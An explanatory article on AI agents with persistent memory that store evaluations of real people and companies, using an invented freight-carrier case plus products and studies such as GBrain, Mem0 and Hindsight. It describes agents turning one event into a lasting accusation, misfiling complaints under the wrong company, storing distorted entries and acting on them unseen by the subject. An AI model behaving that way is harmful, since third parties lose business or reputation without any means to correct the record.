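# AI agents with memory and the judgments they store about real people and companies

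## What it means for an AI agent to hold a judgment about someone

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It can read email, search the web, fill in forms, compare prices and place orders with little supervision. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and some of those notes concern people and companies the agent does not work for, such as a supplier, a job applicant or a volunteer who maintains a piece of software. When a note contains an opinion, for example that a supplier is unreliable or an applicant is talented, the agent holds a judgment that can affect how it treats that supplier or applicant months later.

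Agents with memory and access to their users' accounts reached the general public in 2026. In September, Meta launched Muse, which works through the apps a user connects and can negotiate on the user's behalf. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to a dinner party. These are facts rather than judgments, but they concern people who may never have signed up for Muse. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer used it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from the weeks after the launch, reports just over 4 million weekly users, of whom about 3 million typed at least one prompt. On December 2, OpenAI opened its own agents, called dots,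 to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that spots an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or starts a refund request with a shop once the user approves. Such errands bring agents into repeated contact with companies that never chose to deal with them.

### Where an agent keeps a judgment

The model weights are the numbers, set during training, that store what the model learned from its training text. They are the same for every user, and ordinary use does not change them. If newspapers wrote a lot about a freight company before training, the weights may contain some trace of that coverage, but they contain nothing about a delivery that arrived last Tuesday, after training ended.

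The context window is the text a model can use while it produces a reply, including its instructions, the user's messages, opened documents and search results. The window empties when the work ends, so an agent that has only weights and a context window starts every task afresh. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on what they have stored, points out that this makes safety easier to reason about. If the present instructions are sound and the present actions are authorised, nothing left over from earlier tasks can cause harm.

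Persistent memory is text or data kept outside the model and available to the agent in later sessions. It may be a plain file, a database or a set of linked pages, and each item in it is called an entry. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe typical entries as separate inferences about the user, which the agent stores in ordinary language and uses as context for later requests. Entries therefore reach the model through its context window. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when models should forget long-term memories, cites users who extracted the hidden instructions of commercial assistants. The extracted text suggests that these systems usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The model therefore receives an old opinion as a line of text, without the emails or deliveries it was based on.

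A judgment in persistent memory is easier to manage than one in the weights, since anyone with access can read, edit or delete it without retraining the model. It is also easier to pass on, because an owner who switches to a newer model can keep the old notes. The new model then works from opinions that a different model formed.

An agent holds a judgment about someone when an evaluation of them outlasts the session that produced it and can reach the model again when the agent acts. The agent does not need to believe or feel anything. This definition follows the three conditions that Ding and colleagues set for the systems they study: the agent keeps its identity across sessions, maintains durable and changeable records of its own, and can use those records in later action. Records that no later step reads have no effect. A harsh remark in a conversation does not qualify as a judgment if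 it leaves no entry behind.

### Event, generalisation, evaluation

"The 3 March delivery was two days late" records an event. "Late on 4 of 10 orders" is a factual generalisation. "Unreliable" is an evaluation, and entries of this kind are stored judgments. An agent can derive the generalisation from a series of events and the evaluation from the generalisation, but each step loses information.

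The record says when the delivery arrived and that it was two days late, and anyone with the order and the delivery note can check both. But it leaves out whether snow had closed the road, whether the buyer had supplied the wrong address, and whether the delay mattered to anyone.

The count of 4 in 10 leaves out the dates, the length of each delay and the causes. Four late deliveries in one icy January and four spread across a year produce the same entry. The count does keep its denominator, so a reader can see how much evidence it rests on. If every order has the same independent chance of arriving late, four late orders in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69% (a 95% interval, by Wilson's method). One late order out of one is compatible with a rate from about 21% to 100%, which makes it very weak evidence, but a reader can see from the entry that it rests on a single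 order.

The word "unreliable" doesn't record how many of a carrier's orders were late, or out of how many. It also adds things that were never in the delivery notes: a standard for how late is too late, a claim that the carrier is at fault and not the weather, and a forecast about the next order. Many different histories lead to the same word, so nobody can recover the history from it. The agent also can't revise the word by arithmetic. If an eleventh order arrives on time, "4 of 10 late" becomes "4 of 11 late", but "unreliable" stays the same unless the agent decides to reconsider it.

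Summarising can do the same damage on a larger scale. Ding and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses its entries, it can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still produce a summary that scores well on general tests of recall. The wording of an entry can also change. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who moves from one company's agent to another's, and whose stored preference for emails that "get quickly to the point" becomes "ignores email niceties". Their example is hypothetical and concerns the agent's own user, but a description of a supplier could turn into a criticism just as easily.

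### An invented example: Corvane Freight

In this fictional example, a small furniture workshop uses an AI agent to order timber and book carriers. A delivery by one carrier, Corvane Freight, is due on 3 March and arrives on 5 March. The agent emails Corvane's account manager, Mara Lind, who apologises and promises to find out what went wrong. The agent writes to its memory: "Corvane Freight is unreliable. Mara Lind, the account manager, mishandled the 3 March delivery."

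This is the agent's only order with Corvane, so its evaluation is based on one event rather than a count of several. The sentence about Lind is worse because it looks like a record of an event, with a name and a date, but "mishandled" assigns fault, and the agent has no evidence about fault. Lind answered an email and may have had nothing to do with the lorry. The next time the workshop needs a carrier, the two sentences return to the model's context and the agent books someone else.

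### Agents that keep files on real people

At least one working system, GBrain, instructs agents to write entries of this sort about real, named people. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, built it as a memory for the agents that work on his behalf. The April build specification, *GBrain* (Tan, 2026), divides each page in two. The upper part is the "compiled truth", also called the "intelligence assessment", which the agent rewrites as new information arrives. The lower part, "the evidence base", is a timeline of dated events that the agent can add to but not rewrite. The collection then held 1,222 files on people. In the project's later README, Tan counts 24,585 people and 5,339 companies, and describes an agent that takes in meetings, emails, tweets and voice calls while he sleeps.

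The instructions for writing these pages are public, and Tessl's *enrich* reproduces them in a registry of instruction files for agents. A page on a person has a "State" heading for "Hard facts only" and, further down, an "Assessment" heading for "Your read on this person. Strengths, gaps, trajectory." Separating the two is good practice, and so is a rule under "Communication Style" that the agent must label each line as observed, self-described or inferred. Under that rule, "One data point is a timeline entry, not a pattern," and confidence starts low after one interaction and becomes high only after five or more. If the workshop's agent had followed the rule for everything it wrote, it would have recorded the late delivery only in a timeline. But the template applies the rule to how a person communicates and does not repeat it under "Assessment", where a mistake would do the person more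 harm. The template for companies has no "Assessment" heading, so this design tells the agent to assess only individuals. The files show what Tan's agents are instructed to write, but they are not evidence that any particular assessment is wrong or unfair.

### Owner, subject and developer

The owner is the person or organisation an agent works for and whose instructions it follows. In the example, the owner is the workshop. The subject is the person or company a judgment is about. One entry can have several subjects, and the entry in the example has two, Corvane Freight and Mara Lind. The developer is the company that builds the agent and decides what it records and who can see those records. These roles can overlap, as they do for Tan, who designed the memory that his own agents use.

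The subject usually doesn't know the entry exists. Lind has no account with the agent's developer, and nobody notifies her. The controls that developers advertise are for the owner. Muse's user can tell it to "forget" things and can inspect an audit trail of what it has done. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that ChatGPT's user gets a summary page of what the system has remembered, with options to correct or dismiss details. Security measures that protect the owner make the entry even harder for the subject to reach. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, which no one else's agent can access. Meta has also announced a version that encrypts everything on the machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not look up an entry about Lind even if she asked it to.

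The effects are also hard for Corvane to notice. It receives no order and no rejection that mentions 3 March, so the result looks the same as a customer finding a cheaper carrier or having nothing to ship.

Owners may be unaware of an entry too. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a direct request to remember something. Since 2025, a background process has drawn on many past conversations without waiting for a request, and OpenAI now writes of applying memory to hundreds of millions of users. One of its examples of a remembered instruction, "don't bring up Stan again", concerns someone other than the user. Frazier and Joseph ask how users would know what an agent has logged about them, and how they would correct it. Both would be harder for someone like Stan, who has no login to the user's account.

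### The case for letting agents remember

An agent that forgot everything would be a poor buyer. If a timber dealer invoices the workshop for goods it never delivered, and the agent notices, the workshop needs the agent to recognise that dealer when the next invoice comes. The same goes for a carrier that adds charges after agreeing a price. Businesses have always remembered who cheated them, and few people would call it unfair. Memory protects honest suppliers too, because a carrier that has delivered on time for years has earned an advantage, and a customer can give it that advantage only by remembering its record. Ding and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with what can go wrong, call the case for persistence strong because it lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt to its circumstances without retraining.

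It is less obvious that the agent needs to store opinions, since it could keep a record of events and weigh them afresh each time. That would be easier to check, but a long history takes up room in the context window and has to be read again for every order. The agent that dealt with the fraudulent invoice had the whole correspondence, and a later session working from a one-line record of the event may judge it less well. Some warnings also need to be blunt to be useful. Tan's two-part page, which gives a short assessment with the evidence below it, is a reasonable compromise, but only if the agent consults the evidence before acting on the assessment.

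Ding and colleagues argue that stored errors matter wherever a record is both retained and consequential. They are answering the objection that most of this worry is unnecessary because much of what agents store is disposable and a wrong preference can be overwritten. That seems right for the owner's own preferences, since someone who likes aisle seats and keeps getting window seats will complain, and the entry will change. Judgments about outsiders are harder to correct because nobody is in a position to complain. If the workshop's agent drops Corvane and the replacement arrives on time, the owner will think the agent is doing its job, and Lind won't see what happened.

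### Three risks

Entrenched error is the risk that a mistaken judgment keeps influencing the agent after better evidence is available. Ding and colleagues describe how a summary written months earlier can override fresh evidence because the system gives it more weight in retrieval. In the example, even if Corvane traced the delay to a wrong address on the workshop's own order form, the agent might still read "unreliable" before its next booking.

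Agents may be biased, judging some people and companies more harshly than others with the same record. After a two-day delay, for example, an agent might describe a little-known carrier as "unreliable" but note that a famous one was "held up by weather". Someone would have to compare the two entries to notice the bias, because neither would reveal it alone.

Defamation is, roughly, communicating a false and damaging statement about someone to a third person. The first harm from the sentence about Mara Lind is a lost order, which happens while the sentence is still only in the workshop's own memory. If the agent repeats the sentence in an email to another of Corvane's customers, or to Lind's employer, it may also become a legal matter.

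Few documented incidents of any of these involve persistent memory. Much of the evidence comes from related settings, such as experiments within a single conversation and lawsuits over false statements that a chatbot produced on the spot. How far this evidence applies to stored judgments has to be argued case by case.

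## How memory systems turn events into stored opinions

The workshop's agent turned one late delivery into "Corvane Freight is unreliable" in a single step, but most memory systems take several. They extract statements from an event, store them, merge them with others, retrieve some for a later task and sometimes draw conclusions from them. A language model does much of this work, and a judgment can replace a fact at any stage.

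### The late delivery, step by step

Extraction turns the material from 5 March into a few short statements. That material consists of the order, the tracking record, Mara Lind's apology and perhaps a message in which the workshop's owner complains that "Corvane let us down". *ThinkFlow* (2026), a paper on memory for conversational agents, describes how Mem0, a popular open-source memory tool, does this. A model picks out the essential facts in a conversation, then chooses whether to add, change or remove an entry or do nothing. For this delivery it might keep "Corvane delivered two days late" or "Corvane let the workshop down". Both are fair summaries, but the second is the owner's opinion. If the entry leaves out whose opinion it was, it looks like a fact about Corvane.

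When the system stores a statement, it attaches data to help find it again. This usually includes a date, the people and companies mentioned, and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that software can search for similar texts. A-Mem, a research system modelled on a card-index method of note-taking, also adds keywords and tags to each note. A tag can add a judgment to a neutrally worded note. If the model tags the note about the 5 March delivery "supplier failures", the note will come up whenever the agent searches for failures.

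Consolidation turns several entries into a shorter one. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version, modeled on how operating systems move data between fast memory and disk. When the context window is about 70% full, MemGPT warns the model, which can then save whatever seems important. When the window is full, the system removes a batch of messages, and a model writes a new summary from them and the previous summary. If one summary reduces the delivery to "problems with Corvane", the model works from that phrase when it writes the next one.

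MemGPT also keeps the removed messages in a searchable database. Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when it could search the messages through MemGPT. The conversations were between people playing assigned characters, so the test shows how much detail a summary can lose but doesn't measure how fairly a summary describes anyone.

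Retrieval starts from a new task, such as booking a carrier in June, and selects the entries that the model will see. It writes nothing new, but it can favour an evaluation over the facts. An influential scoring method comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment with a simulated village in which a language model controlled the inhabitants. Most memories that work by retrieval still use the method, according to Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*. Each entry gets three scores, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1 and adds together:

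score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the system last retrieved the entry, so it halves in just under six days. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it stores the entry, for example 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the entry's embedding is to the embedding of the present situation.

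Suppose the workshop uses Corvane again in May and the delivery is on time. In June, "Corvane is unreliable" might score 0.1 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 1.9. "Corvane's May delivery arrived on time" might score 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, a total of 1.7. These numbers are invented, but an old complaint can rank above newer good news in this way because the scale gives routine events low importance.

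During reflection, the model draws general conclusions from retrieved entries and stores them beside the facts. In *Generative Agents*, this happened two or three times a day, when the importance scores of recent events totaled more than 150. The model read the latest 100 entries, generated three questions that those entries could answer, and retrieved entries for each question. It then wrote five "high-level insights", citing the supporting entries by number.

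Reflection has a clear benefit. The researchers asked a character named Klaus to choose someone to spend an hour with. Without reflection, the system named the neighbour Klaus passed most often, but with reflection it named Maria, who shared his interest in research.

For the workshop, the agent would likely ask what Corvane is like as a carrier and produce an insight such as "Corvane is unreliable (because of 12, 15)". If entry 12 is the late delivery and entry 15 is the owner's complaint about it, the insight cites two entries but rests on the events of one morning. The instruction also calls for five insights, however little the entries contain. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, so "Corvane is unreliable" could then be used to support "small carriers are risky".

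### When a new fact contradicts an old entry

Suppose that in April Corvane traces the delay to a wrong address on the workshop's own order form, and the agent learns this. What happens to the stored opinion "Corvane is unreliable" depends on the memory system.

Mem0's original method could update or delete the old entry. That would help Corvane if the model connected the new fact to the old entry, but it could also remove good evidence. Mem0's developers write that this step was slow and "where context got destroyed", because overwriting sometimes erased key information. In April 2026, according to Mem0's release notes, they replaced the method with one that only adds entries. Mem0's guide to the change gives the example of a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. When two addresses conflict, the more recent one is usually correct. In Corvane's case, the model would have to infer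 that a fact about an order form undermines an opinion about a carrier, which it could do only if retrieval supplied both entries.

Mem0's new method ranks recently used entries higher and unused ones lower, though Mem0 promises that "Nothing is ever deleted or hidden." The method also stores facts that the agent itself generates "with equal weight", according to Mem0's documentation. If the agent tells its owner that it avoided Corvane because Corvane is unreliable, that remark could become another entry against the company.

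Zep records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. Sheverev and colleagues explain that it can therefore report where a user lived in February even after the user has moved. The method suits addresses better than judgments. If the workshop supplied the wrong address, Corvane was never at fault, but a system that closed the old entry in April would still show Corvane as unreliable in March. A person or a model would have to change the entry's end date to match its start date.

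A-Mem goes further in revising old notes. It links each new note to the most similar old ones, and a model then uses the new note to rewrite their descriptions and tags. This is the most promising of these methods for Corvane, because it could change the tag "supplier failures" to "address error". But rewriting can also make an old note more negative. After a second late delivery, the model might rewrite a neutral note about the first to call it an early sign of trouble.

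Many coding agents keep their memory in plain text files, which the model edits as it works. Sheverev and colleagues trace this practice to MemGPT's principle that an agent should manage its own memory. A text file has no built-in rule for handling contradictions, so the model may replace the old line, add a correction underneath, or put the correction in another file and leave the old line as it was. The instructions for Garry Tan's GBrain add a rule that the agent may rewrite an assessment but not the timeline below it.

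### A system that labels its opinions

*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight memory designs, including MemGPT, Mem0, Zep and A-Mem, do not keep facts separate from opinions. The paper makes the case for its authors' own system, Hindsight, which keeps them separate. Three of the seven authors work for Vectorize, which builds Hindsight and offers it as a cloud service. The others work at The Washington Post and Virginia Tech. Vectorize released Hindsight's code in December 2025, according to its *20,000 Stars* (2026).

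Hindsight as the paper describes it divides an agent's memory into four "networks". The examples in this table are invented for the workshop.

| Network | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World | Facts about the outside world | Corvane delivered the 3 March order on 5 March. |
| Experience | What the agent itself did, in the first person | I emailed Mara Lind about the delay. |
| Opinion | The agent's judgments, each with a confidence score | I think Corvane is unreliable because it missed the 3 March delivery. (0.70) |
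| Observation | Neutral summaries of a person, company or other thing | Corvane Freight is a haulage company, and Mara Lind is its account manager. |

Each opinion is a tuple, a fixed list of five items written (t, c, τ, b, E). The statement t includes a short reason. The confidence c runs from 0 to 1, τ is when the agent formed the opinion, b identifies the memory bank that holds it, and E is the set of people, companies and other entities it mentions. For the opinion in the table, c is 0.70 and E contains Corvane Freight.

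An opinion forms when the agent answers a question that calls for a judgment, such as whether to use Corvane again. The system retrieves relevant facts and any existing opinions, and the model writes an answer. The system then prompts a model to find the opinions in that answer, restate them in the first person and give each a confidence score. This prompt includes the question and the answer but not the retrieved facts. A confidence of 0.70 is therefore a model's estimate of how strongly the agent holds an opinion, not the share of orders that were late. A boldly worded answer based on one delivery could receive a high score.

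Latimer and colleagues, who publish their prompts in full, clearly expected the system to form judgments of people. One sample answer for the opinion store begins, "I think Alice is more reliable because she consistently delivers on time". The separate prompt for neutral observations lists "I believe John is reliable" as an opinion to reject, and "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as a good factual observation. The second statement is also an evaluation, and differs mainly in not beginning with "I believe".

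This weakens the division between facts and opinions just where the person or company being described needs it. "I think Corvane is unreliable" would go into the opinion network with a confidence score, but "Corvane is careless with delivery dates" could pass as a neutral observation, which has no confidence score. Ding and colleagues argue more broadly that designers of agent memory have adopted distinctions between kinds of memory without mechanisms to enforce them while an agent is running. In Hindsight, the boundary depends on a model following the wording of a prompt. The published prompts show the model's instructions but not how often it puts an opinion in the wrong place.

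Extraction has a similar weakness. Hindsight's prompt requires the model to record what happened, when, where, who was involved and why it matters, with the "why" covering "ALL emotions, preferences, motivations, significance, nuance". This can help the subject, since an entry that mentions the snow or the wrong address is fairer than "late again". But in her email, Lind apologizes and promises to investigate without explaining the delay, and a model that has to supply motivations may invent one for her.

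### Same facts, opposite opinions

Hindsight also lets the owner choose how the agent forms opinions. Three disposition settings run from 1 to 5: skepticism (trusting to skeptical), literalism (flexible to literal) and empathy (detached to empathetic). A fourth setting, bias strength, runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much the other three matter. At 0 the agent reasons mainly from the facts, and at 1 its instructions encourage strongly opinionated language in the chosen style. The system turns the numbers into sentences in the model's instructions, such as "You are generally trusting", and doesn't use them in any calculation about the evidence.

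Latimer and colleagues describe two agents with identical facts in memory but different settings. The agent with skepticism 1, literalism 2 and empathy 5 might conclude that "Remote work enables creative flexibility and spontaneous innovation." The agent with skepticism 5, literalism 5 and empathy 1 might conclude that "Remote work lacks the structure and accountability needed for consistent performance." The paper offers this as an illustration of the design and doesn't report how often changing the settings reverses an opinion.

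A buyer who handles large advance payments may have good reason to set an agent to be skeptical, just as they might prefer a skeptical accountant. But if two workshops each receive one late delivery from Corvane, a skeptical agent may record that Corvane is a failing carrier, while a trusting agent may record a single mishap. Corvane can't tell that the agents' settings caused the difference. An agent's owner may not remember the settings either, and the opinion tuple has no field for those in force when the agent formed the opinion.

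### How confidence rises and falls

When a new fact arrives, Hindsight looks for opinions that mention the same entities or have a similar meaning. A model compares the fact with each of these opinions and chooses one of four labels. The label determines the new confidence, c′, from the old confidence, c, and a fixed step, α, between 0 and 1:

| The new fact... | New confidence |
|---|---|
| reinforces the opinion | c′ = min(c + α, 1) |
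| weakens it | c′ = max(c − α, 0) |
| contradicts it | c′ = max(c − 2α, 0) |
| is neutral | c′ = c |

The "min" and "max" keep the result between 0 and 1. The system may also rewrite the opinion after a contradiction. Latimer and colleagues give no value for α, but they describe an opinion about the programming language Python whose confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and then falls to 0.55. Those numbers fit an α of 0.15, with one reinforcement followed by one contradiction.

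With that step, suppose the agent holds "Corvane is unreliable" at 0.70 and then receives the news about the wrong address. If the model labels the news a contradiction, confidence falls to 0.70 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.40, so the opinion can remain at 0.40 after losing its only evidence. If the model labels the news as weakening the opinion, confidence falls only to 0.55. If it treats the news as being about an order form, with no bearing on Corvane, confidence stays at 0.70.

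The rule gives the same weight to every reinforcing fact, whether it is a delivery record or a rumour. It also does not check whether those facts are independent. If the agent stores the delay once from the tracking page and again from Lind's apology, the model may count both as reinforcement and raise the confidence from 0.70 to 1.00, even though both refer to the same late lorry.

The order of events also matters, because confidence can't go above 1 or below 0. Suppose Corvane makes ten more deliveries, four late and six on time, and the model treats each late one as reinforcing and each on-time one as weakening. If the late deliveries come first, confidence rises from 0.70 to 1.00 and then falls to 0.10. If the on-time deliveries come first, it falls to 0 and then rises to 0.60. A buyer who wants to know how often Corvane is late would do better with "4 of 10", although giving recent deliveries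 more weight can be defended because they are a better guide to the next one.

The paper describes the rule as keeping opinions "stable but responsive", and the rule improves on the bare word "unreliable", which has no number to adjust. However, the paper's retrieval formulas don't use the confidence score. Hindsight searches by meaning, by keyword, by links between entries and by date. It merges the results according to their rank in each search, and another model then reorders them by relevance. An opinion whose confidence has fallen to 0.10 can therefore reach the model as easily as one at 0.90. Whether the agent discounts it depends on whether the score appears beside the text and how the model interprets that score.

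### What the benchmark results measure

Latimer and colleagues tested Hindsight on two sets of questions about long conversations, LongMemEval and LoCoMo. The version of LongMemEval they used has 500 questions and histories of about 115,000 tokens, or word fragments, over roughly 50 sessions. With a small open model, Hindsight answered 83.6% correctly, compared with 39.0% for the same model with the entire history in its context window. The score rose to 91.4% when the larger Gemini 3 Pro wrote the answers. On LoCoMo, which uses conversations between people, Hindsight scored between 83.2% and 89.6%, depending on the model. The best earlier open system in the comparison scored 75.8%.

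The same model did better with Hindsight than without it, which is good evidence that the memory works. Comparisons with other products are less certain because, for LongMemEval, the researchers took rival systems' scores from another company's report, in which a different model had graded the answers.

Both benchmarks test recall of what people said, when something happened and which facts have changed. Because they were measuring factual recall, Latimer and colleagues set all three dispositions to the neutral value of 3 and kept bias strength at 0.2, so the tests barely exercised the opinion system. The paper reports no test of whether the agent's opinions are true or whether it treats people with similar records alike. An agent could correctly recall that it had judged Corvane "unreliable" even if that judgment was wrong.

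A system that is good at one kind of recall may not be good at others. Sheverev and colleagues, who have their own memory system, tested several products on questions about scientific papers. When each could return about 30,000 characters of text, Hindsight scored 6.53 out of 10 and a simple search of the papers scored 7.25. Their scoring method can't reliably separate systems less than about a point apart, so this is close to a tie. They also cite a finding that systems with near-perfect scores on conversational recall can fall to between 40% and 60% when an agent has to use the same facts in a task, as it would when booking a carrier.

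### Opinions become observations

Hindsight kept opinions in a separate store for only a few months. In version 0.4.0, released in early 2026, Vectorize merged them with the neutral summaries of people and companies into entries called "observations". Upgrading deleted existing opinions but kept the underlying facts, which the system used to write new observations. Vectorize's *Agent memory that learns* explains that the old opinions and summaries worked independently, and that neither captured how knowledge develops over time.

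Each observation lists the facts that support it and when it last changed, but has no confidence score. This is partly an improvement for the subject, because a score like "unreliable, 0.70" can't be checked, whereas an owner who reads "unreliable, 1 supporting fact" can see how little there is behind it. But the new design also drops the label that marked a statement as an opinion, so version 0.4.0 stores "Corvane is a haulage company" and "Corvane is unreliable" as the same type of entry.

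Vectorize's *Observations*, the product's current documentation, includes an example of how an evaluation can appear in such an entry. The observation is "Redis is excellent for caching — fast, reliable, and OSS-friendly". The example counts two supporting facts but displays only one, which is that Redis, a database program, has an open-source licence. A licence has no bearing on speed or reliability. The other fact may justify the praise, but a reader of the page can't tell.

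The default instructions also favour evaluations, though less obviously, by directing the model to record durable statements, such as skills, relationships and recurring patterns, and to filter out whatever is temporary. A model following them could leave the date of a 5 March delivery in the raw facts, because the delivery was a passing event, and put "unreliable" in the observation, because it is worded as a lasting trait. Owners can change the instructions, and one documented alternative limits observations to "stable facts about named individuals only".

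When a new fact contradicts an observation, Hindsight rewrites the observation to include the change. In the documentation's example, "Alice is a Google employee" becomes "Alice works at Meta (previously thought to work at Google)". Keeping the old employer in the record is harmless. For Corvane, the equivalent would be a statement that a wrong address caused the delay, followed by "previously thought unreliable". The agent would then retrieve the accusation every time it retrieved the correct explanation.

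When the current product answers a question, it first searches summaries the owner has chosen to keep, then observations, and finally the raw facts. If newer information is waiting for consolidation, it checks an observation against the facts. Otherwise, it uses the observation directly, though an up-to-date observation can still be inaccurate. Vectorize's settings still include skepticism, literalism and empathy, so two agents with the same memory can answer the same question about Corvane differently.

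### Entries about other people in consumer assistants

Vectorize's customers are mostly developers, who can read and change its prompts, while people who use Muse or ChatGPT see a finished product. The developers' own examples of entries about other people are facts (the dinner guests' diets) and an instruction (the request not to mention Stan), rather than stored judgments. The instruction could easily become a judgment if a model condensed several complaints about Stan into "Stan is a bad influence" when the user had only asked it not to mention him.

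## How false or misattributed claims get into memory

A memory system can turn an accurate record into an unfair opinion, as the workshop's agent did with Corvane's late delivery. The record itself can also be wrong. The model may misread its material, or the system may confuse people or companies with similar names. The agent may get only its owner's side of a dispute, or someone may plant a claim for their own gain. Better software can reduce misreadings and mix-ups, but a system that works as designed can still store a one-sided account or an advertisement.

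### Misreading

When a language model invents or distorts a detail, researchers call the result a hallucination. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, survey the forms this takes in agents. For memory, they distinguish retrieval errors, where the agent brings up something irrelevant or non-existent, from update errors, where it wrongly changes or deletes an entry. They attribute both to the agent assuming its memory is accurate and not checking it.

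The survey traces many of these errors to the moment when a memory is written. A summary drops details and may distort the ones it keeps. When a system merges two similar entries, it may overlook the detail that sets them apart. If a record lacks a time or a place, the model may fill the gap with an assumption.

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often memory products store something wrong. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, and listed about 15,000 facts that a good memory should keep. They ran the conversations through several products and had GPT-4o compare the stored entries with the conversations. On the shorter version of the test, the five products whose entries they could inspect scored between 32% and 62% for accuracy. On the longer version, which adds a lot of irrelevant talk, the scores fell to between 26% and 46%.

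Entries that matched a fact on the researchers' list scored much better than these overall figures, between 86% and 92% on the shorter version. Mem0, for example, stored 16,291 entries, of which 10,556 matched the list and scored 86%. For its overall score to be 61%, the other 5,735 must have averaged about 14%. So the products were fairly dependable on the facts that the researchers thought worth keeping and very poor on everything else they stored. This could hurt a carrier or an account manager, whom an owner may mention only in passing.

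In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system misreads this and stores the opposite, "Dislikes parrots". An agent could similarly store the claim that Corvane is careless after its owner writes "I was wrong to call Corvane careless".

Fewer than 2% of memory updates came out wrong, but most of the products missed more than half of the required updates. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the 2% as a success, because a system can't update a fact it never stored, and few cases reached the updating step.

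*Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) reports far fewer errors. Researchers had ChatGPT combine existing memories with summaries of new conversations, then checked 70 of the results by hand. Six contained errors (about 8.5%), such as joining unrelated pieces of information. This task was easier than HaluMem's, which includes deliberate distractions, so the two rates don't contradict each other. Neither rate estimates how often an agent will misjudge a supplier, because both tests cover what a memory records about the people in the conversation, not about outsiders.

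Once a distorted entry is in memory, it can look like good evidence. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the memory of an agent that handles text and images, and traced their effect on its answers. Distorted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over an undamaged control, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the distorted record. An owner who asked why the agent had rejected Corvane would therefore probably be shown the distorted record as the reason. The damage was smaller when the memory held other evidence on the same point, but an agent with only one recorded delivery from a company has no other evidence to draw on.

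The original mistake is hard to find because it may have happened long before anyone noticed a bad answer. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) traced 160 failures in four memory systems to the earliest step that caused each one. They point out that a system may store a fact correctly and then overwrite it with a bad update, and the error shows up only when a much later question depends on that fact. They also found that systems often failed by losing information or retrieving the wrong entries, without inventing anything. An agent that loses the fact about the wrong address harms Corvane as much as one that makes up a second late delivery.

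### Mistaken identity

A complaint can be accurate in every detail and still end up in the wrong file. Entity resolution is the step that decides which known person or company a mention refers to. Hindsight, the memory system that originally kept opinions in their own store, gives each candidate a score and picks the highest:

score = α × name similarity + β × shared context + γ × closeness in time

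Name similarity can be based on how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. Shared context reflects how often a candidate has appeared alongside the other people and companies in the new text. Closeness in time is higher for a candidate that came up recently. The Greek letters are weights, and Latimer and colleagues give no values for them.

Suppose another furniture maker emails the workshop in June to say that "Corvane" left a load of oak out in the rain. The writer means Corvane Logistics, a separate company that the workshop used once, the year before. The weights and scores in this table are invented:

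| | Weight | Corvane Freight | Corvane Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name similarity | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shared context | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Closeness in time | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **0.65** | **0.59** |

The system files the complaint under Corvane Freight, which had nothing to do with the oak. Both companies score the same on name, so the result depends on the other two measures. Corvane Logistics, the correct company, leads by 0.06 on shared context because the email mentions a warehouse it uses. But Corvane Freight leads by 0.12 on the other measure because the workshop has been discussing it recently. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, Corvane Logistics would have scored higher, 0.62 to 0.60.

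Recency is a sensible clue, since people who use a short name usually mean whoever they were just talking about. But the published formula always picks the company with the highest score, however low the score or narrow the lead, and has no option for "unclear". It also chooses only among companies already in memory, so if the workshop had never used Corvane Logistics, the complaint would go to Corvane Freight unless some other part of the system created a new record.

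Hindsight then links all the entries that mention the same company and gives each link the full weight of 1.0, whether the match was certain or won by a margin of 0.06. The misfiled complaint also counts as a recent mention of Corvane Freight, which makes Corvane Freight a stronger candidate the next time someone writes just "Corvane".

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured this kind of confusion between people who share a first name. They gave a memory system 1,200 unfinished messages to complete, such as one about the time of a meeting with "Alex". In 223 of them, the name could refer to more than one person. The system retrieved a fact about the wrong person in 145 of those 223 (65%) and in none of the others. In 94 of the 145, the right fact came first and the wrong person's fact appeared further down, so a test that looked only at the top result would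 have missed these errors. The two language models in the study sometimes repeated such errors in what they wrote.

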